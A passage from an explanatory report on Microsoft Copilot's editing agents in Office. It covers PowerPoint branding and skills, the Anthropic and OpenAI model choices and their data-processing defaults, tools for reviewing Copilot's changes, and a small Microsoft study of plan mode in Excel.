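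Most companies also want their presentations to look alike, and Singh's team at first underestimated how much this mattered. Singh told Microsoft that he would rank one of the early versions of the PowerPoint agent as the best of all, but it was also "the one that everyone hated". The team had designed it to work independently, the way Singh uses PowerPoint. He starts with some information and no template, and looks for the best way to present it.

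Many users cannot choose their own design because their employer has set the fonts, colours and logo. If a beautiful slide ignores these, someone has to rebuild it before a client sees it. The team had judged each presentation by itself, without considering whether it matched the company's others, as users needed. Singh gives no figures, and "everyone" is surely an exaggeration, but the team took the complaint seriously enough to redesign the agent around templates and brand rules. By February 2026, Microsoft was telling administrators that Copilot would preserve a presentation's formatting, structure and branding, according to itelio's *(Updated) Agent Mode in Microsoft Copilot for PowerPoint for the web*, a translated copy of the notice.

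### How company templates work now

A PowerPoint template contains a company's fonts, colours and slide layouts. Each layout is for one kind of slide and has placeholders that fix where the title, text and pictures go. Lee writes that Copilot uses the template as its main source for styling. It supplements this with a Brand Kit, a collection of logos, colours, image styles and guidance on tone that a company can set up for Copilot. Copilot finds company templates in the Brand Kit or in a central SharePoint library. It also takes styling from the user's open presentation.

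The quality of the template affects the result. Microsoft's *Keep your presentation on brand with Copilot* describes a starter template the company built with clearly named layouts, so that Copilot can identify what each is for and pick the right one. By that reasoning, a layout called "Chart with caption" should be more useful than one called "Custom layout 7". This guidance is older than edit mode, but in March 2026 the product team still recommended templates with example slides and brand information.

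To make the warehouse slides, the manager opens a presentation in the company template and asks for a five-slide update from the Word report. Copilot may first ask about the audience and structure, as Neowin described in March. It then has to choose layouts, cut several pages of text to a few lines, and build a chart that compares the old and new costs.

Errors in the Word report can also carry over to the slides. If the report wrongly lists $430,000, the slides will probably repeat it, and comparing the two files won't reveal the error. So the manager has to compare the slides with the budget itself.

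Cutting the text risks removing important conditions. The slide title "Warehouse opens 15 October" is short and clear, but it omits that the opening depends on the fire inspection.

A lost style can be harder to notice than a lost condition. If Copilot puts text in a loose text box instead of the layout's placeholder, the slide may look perfect at first. When the company changes its template, text in placeholders will take on the new design, but the loose text may not. Brand Kits can fail more obviously. Two people on the March call reported that their kits kept disappearing, and the product team asked them for details because it was possibly a bug.

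### Skills in PowerPoint

PowerPoint also has skills, including built-in ones that users can pick from a menu. Microsoft's May notice, *PowerPoint for Windows desktop* (2026), introduced "Visualize this slide", which turns a text-heavy slide into a more visual one. Other built-in skills suggest improvements slide by slide or predict audience questions.

Microsoft added two more built-in skills to early access in September. "Sharpen slide titles" rewrites each title to state the slide's conclusion, according to Microsoft's *'Sharpen slide titles' built in skill in PPT Copilot (web)* (2026). "Explain this presentation" is for people who need to quickly understand a presentation they have received. It reads the slides, charts, tables and speaker notes, and returns the main points, key numbers and open questions, according to Microsoft's *'Explain this presentation' built in skill in PPT Copilot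 (Web)* (2026).

From early September, administrators could also add skills containing their own organisation's guidance, according to Microsoft's *Organization skills support in Copilot for PowerPoint (Frontier release)* (2026). The warehouse company could write a skill for project updates that tells Copilot to always put costs on the second slide and list any conditions attached to a date. That would reduce the risk of Copilot leaving out the fire inspection, although the model could still fail to follow the instruction.

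Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot September 2026 updates* (2026) says that administrators can send these skills to chosen people or to everybody, so users may see skills they did not add. Administrators have less control over the built-in skills. Microsoft (2026) told them in June that they could not switch these on or off individually, but that those that need Anthropic's model follow the organisation's setting for that model.

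Office Watch also reported that Copilot would be able to continue long PowerPoint jobs after the user closes the app, and send a notification when it finishes or needs an answer. Microsoft planned this for October. As with long jobs in Excel, the user could do something else in the meantime.

### Why correctness is harder to define

A program can check some parts of a report or presentation, much as Copilot checks formulas in Excel. For example, it can test whether a heading has the right style, whether a slide uses the company's font, or whether the cost on slide 2 equals the cost in the budget. Microsoft has not said whether Copilot runs such tests in Word or PowerPoint.

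Calculation can't settle choices of tone, emphasis and layout. If the manager runs "Sharpen slide titles" on a slide called "Warehouse update", Copilot could write "Warehouse opens six weeks late and costs 15% more" or "Warehouse on course to open before November". Both fit the facts, but the first prepares the leadership for a difficult discussion, while the second encourages them to move on to the next slide. Which is right depends on what the manager wants the audience to do, and perhaps on how frank the company expects its managers to be.

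An AI grader can judge such questions, but probably not very reliably. The grader that Gao and colleagues tested often failed to tell a correct workbook from a faulty one, even though that task had a right answer. When two titles are both accurate but differ in emphasis, there may be no right answer to check the grader against.

In *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Word*, Microsoft says it evaluated Copilot through manual and automatic testing and continues to do so through users' feedback, but it gives no scores. Feedback is useful for judging tone and layout, since users know whether they like a paragraph. It is much less useful for catching factual errors, because a manager who has not noticed a wrong budget figure may still give the report a thumbs-up. Errors may also build up when Copilot edits the same document many times, a problem that the DELEGATE-52 experiment, covered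 later, examined.

This makes Microsoft's choice of audience a little surprising. When Hendrich announced the new Word features on 8 April, the post said they were for legal, finance and compliance professionals, for whom "document integrity is non-negotiable". Two weeks later, when Microsoft announced general availability, it said it still had to improve the quality and correctness of complex edits, including those in legal documents. So a lawyer who asks Copilot to tighten one clause of a contract should also read the clauses that Copilot had no reason to change.

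## Choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI models

In Word, Excel and PowerPoint, users with a paid Copilot licence can choose which company's model does the editing. According to Microsoft's notice to administrators about PowerPoint (2026), the model menu is in the top right corner of the Copilot pane. It lists OpenAI and Anthropic models along with Auto, the default setting, which lets Copilot select the model.

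News reports about the menu often confuse three things:

- **Availability.** Microsoft has added a model to an app, so users can select it if their organisation allows it.
- **The provider setting.** Each tenant, meaning an organisation's account in Microsoft 365, either allows a provider such as Anthropic or blocks it. If the administrators have not decided, Microsoft's default applies.
- **The default model.** This is the model that answers when the user has not picked one.

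When a company's tenant allows Anthropic models by default, staff can choose Claude in Excel. But if they leave the menu on Auto, Copilot might still send every request to GPT.

### How Claude reached the three apps

Microsoft added Claude to Copilot on 24 September 2025, but only in Researcher, an agent that compiles reports, and Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. The Office apps kept using OpenAI models at first, according to Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025). Administrators had to opt in to Claude, and Anthropic's commercial terms governed its use. Microsoft added Claude to Excel in November, while Agent Mode was still in preview.

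On 7 January 2026 Anthropic became a subprocessor, a company that processes customer data on Microsoft's behalf under Microsoft's contract terms. According to Microsoft's documentation, subprocessors may use the data only to provide the service Microsoft hired them for. According to itelio's *Coming Soon*, a copy of the notice to administrators, Microsoft also switched Anthropic on by default for most commercial customers. It left Anthropic off in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). Customers there who had already opted in had to do so again. Microsoft did not offer Claude in government clouds.

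Microsoft added the choice of model to PowerPoint between early April and early May. On 30 April it announced Claude for Word, with a rollout from mid to late May. Claude would be on by default in most of the world, but an administrator would have to enable it in the EU, EFTA and the UK.

Four days later, on 4 May, the administrator setting mentioned earlier took effect in those regions. It allowed Claude in Excel and PowerPoint even if administrators had never enabled Anthropic for the whole tenant, and it was on by default, subject to Anthropic's capacity. Word was to follow in the summer, according to itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. Some older tenants may have had a different default. In its documentation, Microsoft confirmed the default only for European tenants created after 25 March 2026 and told older ones to check their notices.

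The two dates for Word probably refer to different settings. European administrators who enabled Anthropic for the whole tenant could get Claude in Word in May, while those who relied on the new setting had to wait until summer. The May rollout may also have been late, since *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude* (Berry, 2026) still described Word as the next app in line on 12 June.

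### Whether Claude became the default model in May

According to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*, Claude became the default model for Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint in May 2026, with Word to follow later in the year. IDM very probably misunderstood the 4 May setting, which also covered Excel and PowerPoint first, with Word to follow. Microsoft's notice announced only that Anthropic's models would be "available by default", and only in Europe. Its worldwide notice for PowerPoint listed Auto as the default selection. Berry, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, wrote in June that Claude did not replace the default GPT models in Copilot.

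The mistake was easy to make because Microsoft's documentation describes the setting as allowing Copilot to "use Anthropic models by default when generating or refining content". Taken literally, this means that Copilot uses Claude unless the user picks another model. Auto may have chosen Claude often in those tenants, but Microsoft has not published how often Auto selects each model. If Microsoft had replaced Auto with Claude as the default selection, however, it would presumably have told administrators in the notice.

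Claude was the default in some other products, which may have added to the confusion. Berry lists Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's workspace for long tasks, and the AI features in SharePoint, where users could not choose a model.

### GPT-5.6 as the "preferred" model

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its new GPT-5.6 would become the preferred model in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Chat and Cowork (*GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, with Sol for flagship uses, Terra for enterprise uses and Luna for high-volume uses.

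OpenAI did not define "preferred", and some journalists reported it as "default". *Microsoft 365 Copilot to get GPT-5.6 default model* (Tarre, 2026) used "default" in the headline and "preferred" in the first sentence. "Preferred" most likely meant that Auto would now choose GPT-5.6 for many tasks, while users could still select other models. Microsoft added Claude Opus 5 to Copilot two weeks later, so it had not settled on a single supplier.

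IDM's headline about OpenAI winning back the default fits Cowork, which had launched with Claude. It probably doesn't fit Excel and PowerPoint, where Claude was likely not the default before.

The July announcement also changed who may process the data. Until then, Microsoft had run all of Copilot's OpenAI models on Azure, its own cloud, and OpenAI had no access to customer data. Now Microsoft could also send requests to models that OpenAI runs on its own infrastructure, so OpenAI became a subprocessor as well. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) told administrators that this option would be off at first on 9 July and would turn on automatically on 24 July unless they selected "No users".

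Jain (2026), in *OpenAI as a Copilot Subprocessor*, found that some customers received a different notice, under which the option stays off until an administrator enables it. Jain attributes this to Microsoft sending a separate version to customers with special compliance needs or contracts. Administrators therefore cannot assume that another company's default applies to their own.

Selecting "No users" does not remove GPT from Copilot, because the models that Microsoft runs on Azure remain. A model's name does not always indicate where it runs. GPT-5.6, for example, can run on Microsoft's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, and a user who picks it from the menu may see no difference.

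### New models and automatic routing since September

The model menu changes often. Microsoft lists 11 language model additions to Copilot between 27 April and 11 November 2026, counting the GPT-5.6 family once. Six came from Anthropic and five from OpenAI. The list omits two models that arrived around the start of October.

On 22 September Microsoft announced Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and several other Copilot products. *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (rquickenden, 2026) presented automatic routing as part of the same update. PowerPoint had had the Auto setting since April, but Microsoft now gave it a more prominent role. In November Spataro wrote that Auto selects both the model and the amount of effort for each task, balancing quality, speed and cost. More effort generally means the model reasons for longer before it answers. Reconciling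 two budgets may need much more reasoning than correcting the capital letters in a heading.

About a week after the September announcement, Microsoft began adding GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to Copilot. The models came first to Cowork and Copilot Studio, where customers pay for usage, and then to Word, Excel and PowerPoint over the following week, according to Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026).

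Some models reach the Office apps later than other parts of Copilot, or not at all. Microsoft announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 11 November for Cowork and Copilot Studio only (*Available today*, 2026). News of a new model "in Copilot" may therefore be irrelevant to someone who mainly uses edit mode in Excel.

### Who can switch a provider off

Users can avoid Claude by picking a GPT model, but only an administrator can block Anthropic for the whole organisation. The administrator needs the Global Administrator role or, since at least June, the narrower AI Administrator role. The setting is in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, under "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors". Turning Anthropic off there removes Claude from users' menus.

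Since late April 2026, administrators have also been able to allow a provider only for certain people. They can name up to 999 users and groups in any combination, according to Microsoft. A company could let its accountants use Claude in Excel, for example, while its legal department stays with OpenAI. The control generally applies to a provider rather than a single model, so the company can't approve Claude Sonnet and reject Claude Opus. If it allows Anthropic, its staff may get new Claude models without further approval. Models for which Anthropic keeps the data, such as Claude Fable 5, have their own control.

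Blocking a provider can also disable features that depend on it. Berry wrote in June that Cowork and the AI features in SharePoint did not work without Anthropic. Blocking Anthropic has less effect in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, where OpenAI's models can do the same kinds of edits.

### What changes on 9 December

Lamanna (2026), who runs Copilot at Microsoft, announced on 5 November in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that organisations in the EU and EFTA would be able to use Claude with processing inside those regions by the end of the year. Lamanna noted that the Anthropic setting was off by default there but administrators could enable it.

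Within days, Microsoft announced that it would reverse this default. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) and erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) both describe the notice, MC1546438. On 9 December, Microsoft will enable Anthropic for all users in EU and EFTA tenants whose administrators have not made a selection. Existing selections of all users, no users, or specific users and groups will not change.

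A companion notice, MC1546435, announces the same change for the UK, according to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates*. However, the UK is outside the EU Data Boundary, and Microsoft has announced no equivalent commitment to process the data in the UK. *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report by The Register that Anthropic processes UK customers' data in the US.

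This table shows Microsoft's default for Claude when administrators have made no selection:

| From | Most commercial tenants | EU and EFTA | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | Off | Off | Off |
| 7 January 2026 | On | Off | Off |
| 4 May 2026 | On | On in Excel and PowerPoint for many tenants, otherwise off | On in Excel and PowerPoint for many tenants, otherwise off |
| 9 December 2026 (planned) | On | On, with processing due to move inside the EU Data Boundary | On, with processing outside the EU Data Boundary |

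On 9 December, the Munich company's staff will be able to use Claude in more places, but none of these changes makes it the default model. Copilot will still choose the model for anyone who leaves the menu on Auto.

Administrators who deliberately limited Claude to the Office apps have the most reason to check their settings. Microsoft is retiring that option and will move these tenants to "All users", which also makes Claude available in Researcher, Copilot Studio and other products. A company might have accepted Claude for formatting spreadsheets but not for agents that its staff build. To prevent this wider access, administrators have to select "No users" or name particular users and groups before the 9 December deadline. The setting won't let them limit those users to the Office apps. They can still turn off Anthropic after the deadline, but some staff may already have used Claude in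 the other products by then.

### Where the data go

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's contractual commitment to store and process customer data from Microsoft 365 and other services within the EU and EFTA. Lamanna says it goes beyond what regulators require. Processing data outside the boundary is therefore not automatically illegal, but a company may have promised its own clients to keep their data in Europe.

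Under the arrangement that began in May, Microsoft stored customer data inside the boundary but sent some of it outside for Claude to process. If an employee in Munich opened a workbook of salaries and picked Claude, for example, the workbook stayed in Europe, but Copilot sent the request and the relevant parts of the workbook to Anthropic's model. Microsoft told administrators that it encrypted the data in transit and stored no customer data outside the boundary.

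In June, the data went from Azure to Anthropic's servers in Amazon and Google data centres, mainly in the US. Berry warned that Anthropic's status as a subprocessor might not be enough for some companies to comply with EU data protection law or their own rules, and advised companies with doubts to disable Anthropic until they had answers. Berry expected Microsoft to bring Claude into European data centres eventually, but saw no sign of when that would happen.

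Microsoft at first responded mainly with contractual protections. Its product terms and data protection terms cover Claude, and Lamanna writes that customer data is not used to train generative foundation models. The move into the EU Data Boundary is a better response because it changes where the data is processed, but UK customers still have only the contractual protections. EU administrators should confirm that processing has moved before they rely on the boundary, because the default changes on 9 December and Lamanna promised the move only by the end of 2026.

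Choosing GPT does not always solve the problem either. The EU Data Boundary covers models that OpenAI runs itself, with some exceptions, but Microsoft's commitments to process data within a particular country do not. According to Jain, these models also lack several certifications, including PCI DSS for payment card data and HITRUST, which is common in healthcare. A hospital that blocks Anthropic over its data terms should therefore check the OpenAI setting too.

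### Why Claude Fable 5 has separate terms

Anthropic requires data retention for some of its most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Microsoft added Fable 5 to Cowork in June as an early-access option and offered a limited private preview in Excel and PowerPoint. It intended the preview for evaluation and experiments, not production work. According to itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*, Anthropic retains prompts and responses as an independent processor under its own terms.

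*Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic keeps the data for at least 30 days, and for up to two years if its systems have flagged the content. GitHub (2026), a Microsoft subsidiary with its own Copilot for programmers, explains that Fable 5.2 requires retention by default to run Anthropic's automatic systems for detecting misuse, called safety classifiers. GitHub offers some large customers an exemption.

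Customers who use these models are again in roughly the same position as in September 2025, when anyone who used Claude in Copilot had to accept Anthropic's terms. Microsoft's product and data protection terms do not cover the data that Anthropic stores. Microsoft evidently saw a risk for itself too, since it limited its own employees' use of Fable 5.

Microsoft keeps these models off by default everywhere, and the change on 9 December does not affect them. Administrators have to enable them separately, and users then see a message that the provider keeps their prompts and responses. Without this message, somebody who has used Claude Opus in Excel for months may assume that every Claude model has the same terms.

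### Why Microsoft uses several suppliers

Microsoft argues publicly that the best model keeps changing and depends on the task. "Every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill," Spataro told Fortune in March, in an interview that IDM quotes. Because Microsoft offers models from several suppliers, customers can use the new best model without buying another product, moving their files or negotiating another contract. This is practical because Microsoft can replace the Excel agent's model without rebuilding the rest of the agent.

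New models come out so often that a company with a three-year contract with one supplier could easily spend part of that time using the weaker model. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September, only a week after Microsoft announced GPT-6 Sol for Copilot.

Microsoft also has commercial reasons to offer both companies' models. Berry thinks it wants to depend less on OpenAI and to make Copilot the layer through which customers reach competing models. This makes customers less likely to be locked in to one model supplier but more dependent on Microsoft. A company whose files, permissions and standing instructions are all in Microsoft 365 can switch from GPT to Claude in two clicks, but could need years to leave Copilot. Having more suppliers probably also helps Microsoft negotiate prices. Microsoft sells both companies' models to developers too, and when it announced its partnership with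 Anthropic, it advertised Azure as the only cloud with the leading models of both Claude and GPT.

OpenAI benefits from access to people who already work in Office all day. Its July announcement describes Microsoft 365 as a place where millions of people write, analyse and create. Under the companies' agreement, amended in April 2026, Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud provider, but OpenAI may now serve customers on any cloud. Microsoft also sends some requests to OpenAI's own service, which gives OpenAI a more direct role in Copilot. Being called the preferred model is also good advertising, which may be why OpenAI used a phrase that sounds like a victory over Anthropic without defining it.

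Anthropic gains the same kind of access, including to large companies that would be slow to approve a new supplier on their own. But it also competes with Microsoft, its customer, for some Office users, even as Microsoft promotes its models. Microsoft built Copilot Cowork closely with Anthropic, and at launch it used the same harness as Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product. In November, Anthropic launched Claude Sheets and other office tools in the same week that news broke of Microsoft's plan to enable Claude by default in the UK.

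Given these interests, when Microsoft praises choice or OpenAI announces a preferred model, customers should ask for test results before changing how they work. The argument for several models may still be right.

### Predictability and cost

Customers give up some control when they use Auto. Office Watch considers the setting fine for simple prompts but worrying for complex tasks, where users should know which model they are using. It also warns that Auto could send work to Microsoft's own, cheaper models without the customer knowing. It does not report that this has happened, but rquickenden wrote in September that Microsoft's models were coming to Copilot soon.

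The concern is greatest for repeated work. Suppose an accountant asks Copilot for the same cash-flow summary every month. If Auto picks Claude in October and GPT in November, the first summary might put overdue invoices on a separate line and the second might include them in the total. Both could be correct, but comparing them would be misleading.

Microsoft replies that users can pick a model themselves. It also wrote in its documentation in early 2026 that Copilot would show when a Claude model was in use. Picking a model prevents switches between suppliers, but results can still vary from run to run, and Microsoft replaces old models, sometimes within months. For a monthly report, specifying the layout and calculations in workbook rules or a skill is therefore safer than relying on one model to keep them consistent.

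Choosing a model can also waste time if people don't know how the models differ. Berry recommends training and guidance for staff. Auto is simpler for most staff, which may be why Microsoft made it the default even though it is less transparent.

Berry expected the expense of a second supplier to push Microsoft towards charging for usage on top of the licence fee, which would make bills harder to predict. By October Microsoft charged this way for Cowork and Copilot Studio, but the ordinary licence still covered Word, Excel and PowerPoint for a flat fee. Users of the apps pay nothing extra for choosing Claude. Heavy users of the premium models may reach a limit and then have to switch to Auto or another model, though Microsoft expects that the vast majority of people will not reach it.

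The flat fee also affects how Auto works, because Microsoft bears the cost of an expensive answer when customers pay the same amount for every request. Office Watch gives a cost per task of $0.13 for GPT-6.1 Sol on its low setting and $0.59 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on medium effort. The settings differ, so this is not a fair comparison of the two models, but it gives an idea of how much Microsoft could save by choosing a cheaper option. Spataro presents the balance between quality and cost as a benefit for customers, which it is if the cheaper model does the job equally well. Microsoft has not published how Auto judges whether it will, or how often that judgment is wrong.

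### Which model suits which task

Microsoft does not appear to have published test results showing which model works best for which task in Word, Excel or PowerPoint. Its announcements, including the January post on Excel, describe the models' strengths only in general terms. OpenAI promised that GPT-5.6 would need fewer rounds of prompting in Word and less manual guidance in PowerPoint, but did not say by how much.

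Microsoft probably has much of this information, since it already tests its agents with AI graders and Auto must use some basis for choosing a model. Publishing even a simple comparison, such as how often each model completed common Excel jobs correctly, would help customers decide when to override Auto. But the comparison might embarrass one of Microsoft's suppliers and would soon be out of date.

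For now, customers choosing between the models have to rely mostly on outside tests and their own experience. Office Watch used general benchmarks and a hands-on test. Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the benchmarks and answered about twice as fast, but GPT-6.1 Sol built the more careful app in the hands-on test. These results may not carry over to Copilot, because a model that does well in another company's software could do worse in Microsoft's. Gao and colleagues' experiment with an Excel agent showed that instructions alone can make a large difference.

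Office Watch advises leaving Copilot on Auto for routine tasks and, if the result is disappointing, running the same prompt with the other model before rewriting it. This is sensible, but in edit mode the comparison is fair only if the user first undoes the changes or returns to a clean copy. Otherwise the second model starts from a file that the first has already altered.

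## The plan mode experiment, and how users check changes

Users need to see what Copilot changed and be able to reverse it before they can reject a bad edit or try another model on the same file. Excel has the most tools for this, Word has one very good one, and PowerPoint has few. These tools deal with edits that Copilot is making or has already made. Plan mode, which Microsoft added to Excel in April 2026, lets users step in before Copilot starts editing. Microsoft's researchers have published an experiment with the prototype.

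### Stopping and undoing an edit

While Copilot works in Excel, the user can watch the changes appear and press a Stop button next to the prompt box. Microsoft announced in its April update that Excel also highlights changes on the grid and puts a green mark on the tab of every modified sheet. The marks last only for that round of work, so a user who starts a 25-minute job and comes back later will probably find none.

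Microsoft does not say that the Stop button reverses changes Copilot has already made. A user who stops Copilot halfway through reorganising a workbook will probably be left with a partly reorganised one, and can then undo the changes or go back to an earlier version.

Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* also recommends turning off autosave before experimenting. This is especially useful in a shared workbook, where everyone with access can see Copilot's changes once the user saves them. If autosave is on, a colleague could copy a wrong forecast into an email before anyone undoes it.

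It is also unclear from Microsoft's Excel help pages whether one press of undo reverses a whole request or only its last step. In *Excel announces undo support for 3rd-party web add-ins*, Microsoft's Wu (2025) said that users could now undo most actions by add-ins and Copilot extensions from outside developers, which also edit through code. The announcement did not cover Copilot's own edits, so it is sensible to test undo on a small request before relying on it for a large one.

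### What Excel's change lists leave out

After Copilot finishes, an Excel user can look for its edits in three main places. One is the links in Copilot's reply, which Microsoft added in November. The other two are older features that also cover edits by people, as Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook* explains.

| Where to look | What the user can find | What the user can miss |
|---|---|---|
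| Links in Copilot's reply | Changed sheets, tables, ranges, charts and shapes | What was there before |
| Show Changes | Who changed a value or formula, when, and usually the previous value | Changes to charts, shapes, PivotTables, formatting and filters, and newly hidden cells |
| Version History | Earlier versions of the whole workbook | Small differences between two versions |

The links help users check changes that Show Changes does not list. Suppose Copilot redraws a sales chart and leaves out April. Show Changes lists nothing because no value or formula has changed, but a link in Copilot's reply can take the user to the chart. Previously, the user had to read Copilot's description and then find the chart. Microsoft has not said whether the links cover every edit or only those that Copilot mentions in its reply.

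Show Changes can also omit a cell's previous value when code, such as a macro or an add-in, made the edit, according to Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel*. Copilot edits through code too, so the same may happen to its changes, though Microsoft has not confirmed this. The user would then see that a cell now contains 400 but not that it used to contain 500.

The list can be empty even if someone has changed the workbook. Excel may clear it if someone edits the workbook in an old version of the program, saves a copy or replaces the file. Any user of Excel for the web can also reset the list for everyone. Nobody can undo the reset, but it does not delete Version History.

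Microsoft has made it easier to tell Copilot's edits from colleagues' edits. In May, Show Changes in Excel for the web began marking changes made with Copilot, according to *What is New in Excel for May 2026* (2026), a repost from Microsoft's Excel blog. Since August, users have also been able to ask Copilot what it changed. Windows Latest's *Microsoft Excel Copilot Canvas feature* (2026) likens this to revisions in Word.

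The comparison is a little generous, because Copilot can report only what is in Excel's own change history, according to Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel*. Its answer therefore has the same gaps as Show Changes. Copilot's ability to help undo specific edits or restore formulas, which *What is New in Excel for August 2026* (2026) also lists, may be more useful. It could save a user from going back to yesterday's version, and losing a day of good work, because of one bad formula.

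### Tracked changes in Word, and their absence in PowerPoint

Word's Track Changes is better suited to review because it marks changes in the text, where the user can accept or reject each one. Microsoft promised in *RM557673* (2026), a February roadmap entry, that all of Copilot's changes in Word would be "fully reviewable and reversible". That promise is most convincing when Track Changes is on from the start. Copilot follows the setting, but if it is off, new text replaces the old, and the user has to rely on undo or earlier versions.

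Tracked changes also cannot show an edit that Copilot should have made but didn't. If Copilot corrects the cost table in the warehouse report but not the summary, only the table is marked. A manager who reviews only the marked changes will approve correct edits and send out a report with two different costs.

A long list of changes is also tiring to read. One of Hendrich's sample prompts has Copilot summarise all unresolved tracked changes and comments at the top of the document. This is a reasonable way to get an overview, but if Copilot also made the changes, the manager is relying on it to describe its own work.

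PowerPoint users have less information for checking Copilot's changes. Copilot displays messages about each step, and users who dislike the result can return to an earlier version, according to Topedia's *Copilot in PowerPoint has been enhanced with a new editing mode* (2026). Microsoft's help page for editing in PowerPoint doesn't mention a list of changes or tracked changes, and only recommends reviewing and verifying the content. After Copilot has restyled 30 slides, the safest check is to compare each one with the old version.

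### How the planning prototype worked

With plan mode, users do part of their checking before the agent edits the workbook. In the prototype that Kumar and colleagues built at Microsoft, the agent first looks at the workbook and the conversation, asks clarifying questions if the request is ambiguous, and then proposes a plan. In their example, a woman wants a household budget, and the agent asks about the time period and her sources of income. She removes an irrelevant debt payments category from the plan and asks for a chart of her spending. She then runs the plan as far as step 4, looks at the result and lets the agent finish.

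The researchers tried to keep planning from becoming tedious. A plan has at most seven one-sentence steps, with no low-level technical details. Users can skip questions, and the agent must not ask a skipped question again. If it needs the answer, it makes an assumption and states it in the plan.

The researchers split the work between two agents because a single agent tried to edit the spreadsheet too early and sometimes tried to edit the plan while carrying it out. In the final design, the planning agent can read the workbook and display a plan but has no tools for editing cells. The acting agent can read the plan and mark steps as in progress or done but cannot rewrite them. Both see the same conversation, and the acting agent takes over only when the user clicks a button.

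This is a stronger safeguard than telling one agent not to edit yet, because a model can fail to follow an instruction but can't use a tool that its harness doesn't provide.

### What 24 people did with it

In February 2026 the researchers tested the prototype on 24 people recruited online. All used spreadsheets regularly, knew how to use formulas and had some experience with AI, but almost none had used an agent in a spreadsheet. Each participant did one task with planning and one with the ordinary agent, which starts editing at once. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind Anthropic's newest models.

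In half the tasks, participants created a personal budget or schedule. In the others, they searched a large dataset for a film to watch or a holiday to book. Each person did two tasks of the same kind, and the researchers varied the order. Participants had about 15 minutes per task, though the researchers allowed up to 20.

The researchers then counted the requirements each person expressed, such as an expense category or a maximum hotel price, and noted when each came up.

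| Result per task | With planning | Without planning |
|---|---|---|
| New requirements (average) | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Share of all requirements stated after Copilot's edits | 14% | over 41% |
| Conversation turns (average) | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the workbook (average) | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Time (average) | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Tokens the model generated (average) | about 11,000 | about 17,000 |

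Participants thus had about the same number of requirements with or without planning, but with planning they stated far more of them before the agent started editing the workbook. This increase came mostly from the clarifying questions. Participants directly answered 88 of the 99 questions, and their answers accounted for 44% of the requirements they stated with planning. The questions also drew out more detail on requirements that participants had already mentioned.

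Planning took about a minute and a half longer, a small delay if it prevents a bad rebuild later. The researchers interpret the lower number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) with planning as a cost saving. It may well be one, but they estimated only the tokens the model wrote, not those it read, and a longer conversation can mean more reading. Part of the difference may also come from the size of the workbooks. The median budget had 4.5 tables with planning and 10.5 without, so the ordinary agent had more to write.

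In other respects the finished workbooks were similar. Budgets made with planning had a median of 9 different features, such as savings goals or a comparison of planned and actual spending, and those made without it had 10.5. In the search tasks, participants used nearly the same number of columns to filter and sort their options either way. Planning affected when people said what they wanted, but there is no sign that it gave them a richer or more personal result.

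### How strong the preference for planning was

After both tasks, participants compared the two versions on a five-point scale. They tended to favour the planning version for enjoyment, exploring ideas, expressing themselves, and getting results worth the effort. They also found they could communicate better with it and steer it more easily. One drawback was that planning drew more of their attention to the tool itself.

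The preference depended heavily on the task and the person. On several measures, people who created a budget or schedule strongly preferred planning, while those searching for a film or holiday were neutral or leaned towards the ordinary agent. Nine participants who gave many requirements upfront in both tasks enjoyed the ordinary agent more. One participant said that if planning took that much work, "I might as well just do that myself". These groups are small, so the results suggest who benefits from planning but don't establish it.

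Even the overall preference comes from only 24 people doing short, personal tasks. Someone who spends ten minutes on a holiday search may judge planning very differently from an accountant who spends two days on a forecast. Planning could be more useful in the longer job because a wrong assumption would waste more time, or less useful because people often discover what they need only after seeing part of the work.

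The introductions to the two versions were also unequal. Before the planning task, the researcher demonstrated the whole process with a gradebook and showed participants how to use the plan. Before the other task, the researcher gave one example request and explained that the AI would start immediately. The researchers acknowledge that this may have affected opinions. The same researcher, the paper's first author, ran every session, and participants explained their answers aloud as they filled in the questionnaire, a situation in which many people would be polite about a new feature.

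Microsoft also had an interest in the outcome, since it employed the researchers and released plan mode in Excel about two months after the sessions. The paper discloses this possible source of bias and reports several results unfavourable to the feature, which adds to its credibility. But a repeat by researchers outside Microsoft, with equal tutorials and private questionnaires, would be much more convincing.

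The preference nearly disappeared when participants rated the spreadsheets from each version separately. Twenty-two of the 24 were very satisfied with the spreadsheet they had made with planning, and 23 with the one they had made without it. Nineteen said the spreadsheet made with planning was what they had been aiming for, and 20 said the same of the other. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the tasks may have been too short to reveal a difference. The satisfaction question probably also hid some of the difference, because participants could only choose between "very satisfied" and "very unsatisfied".

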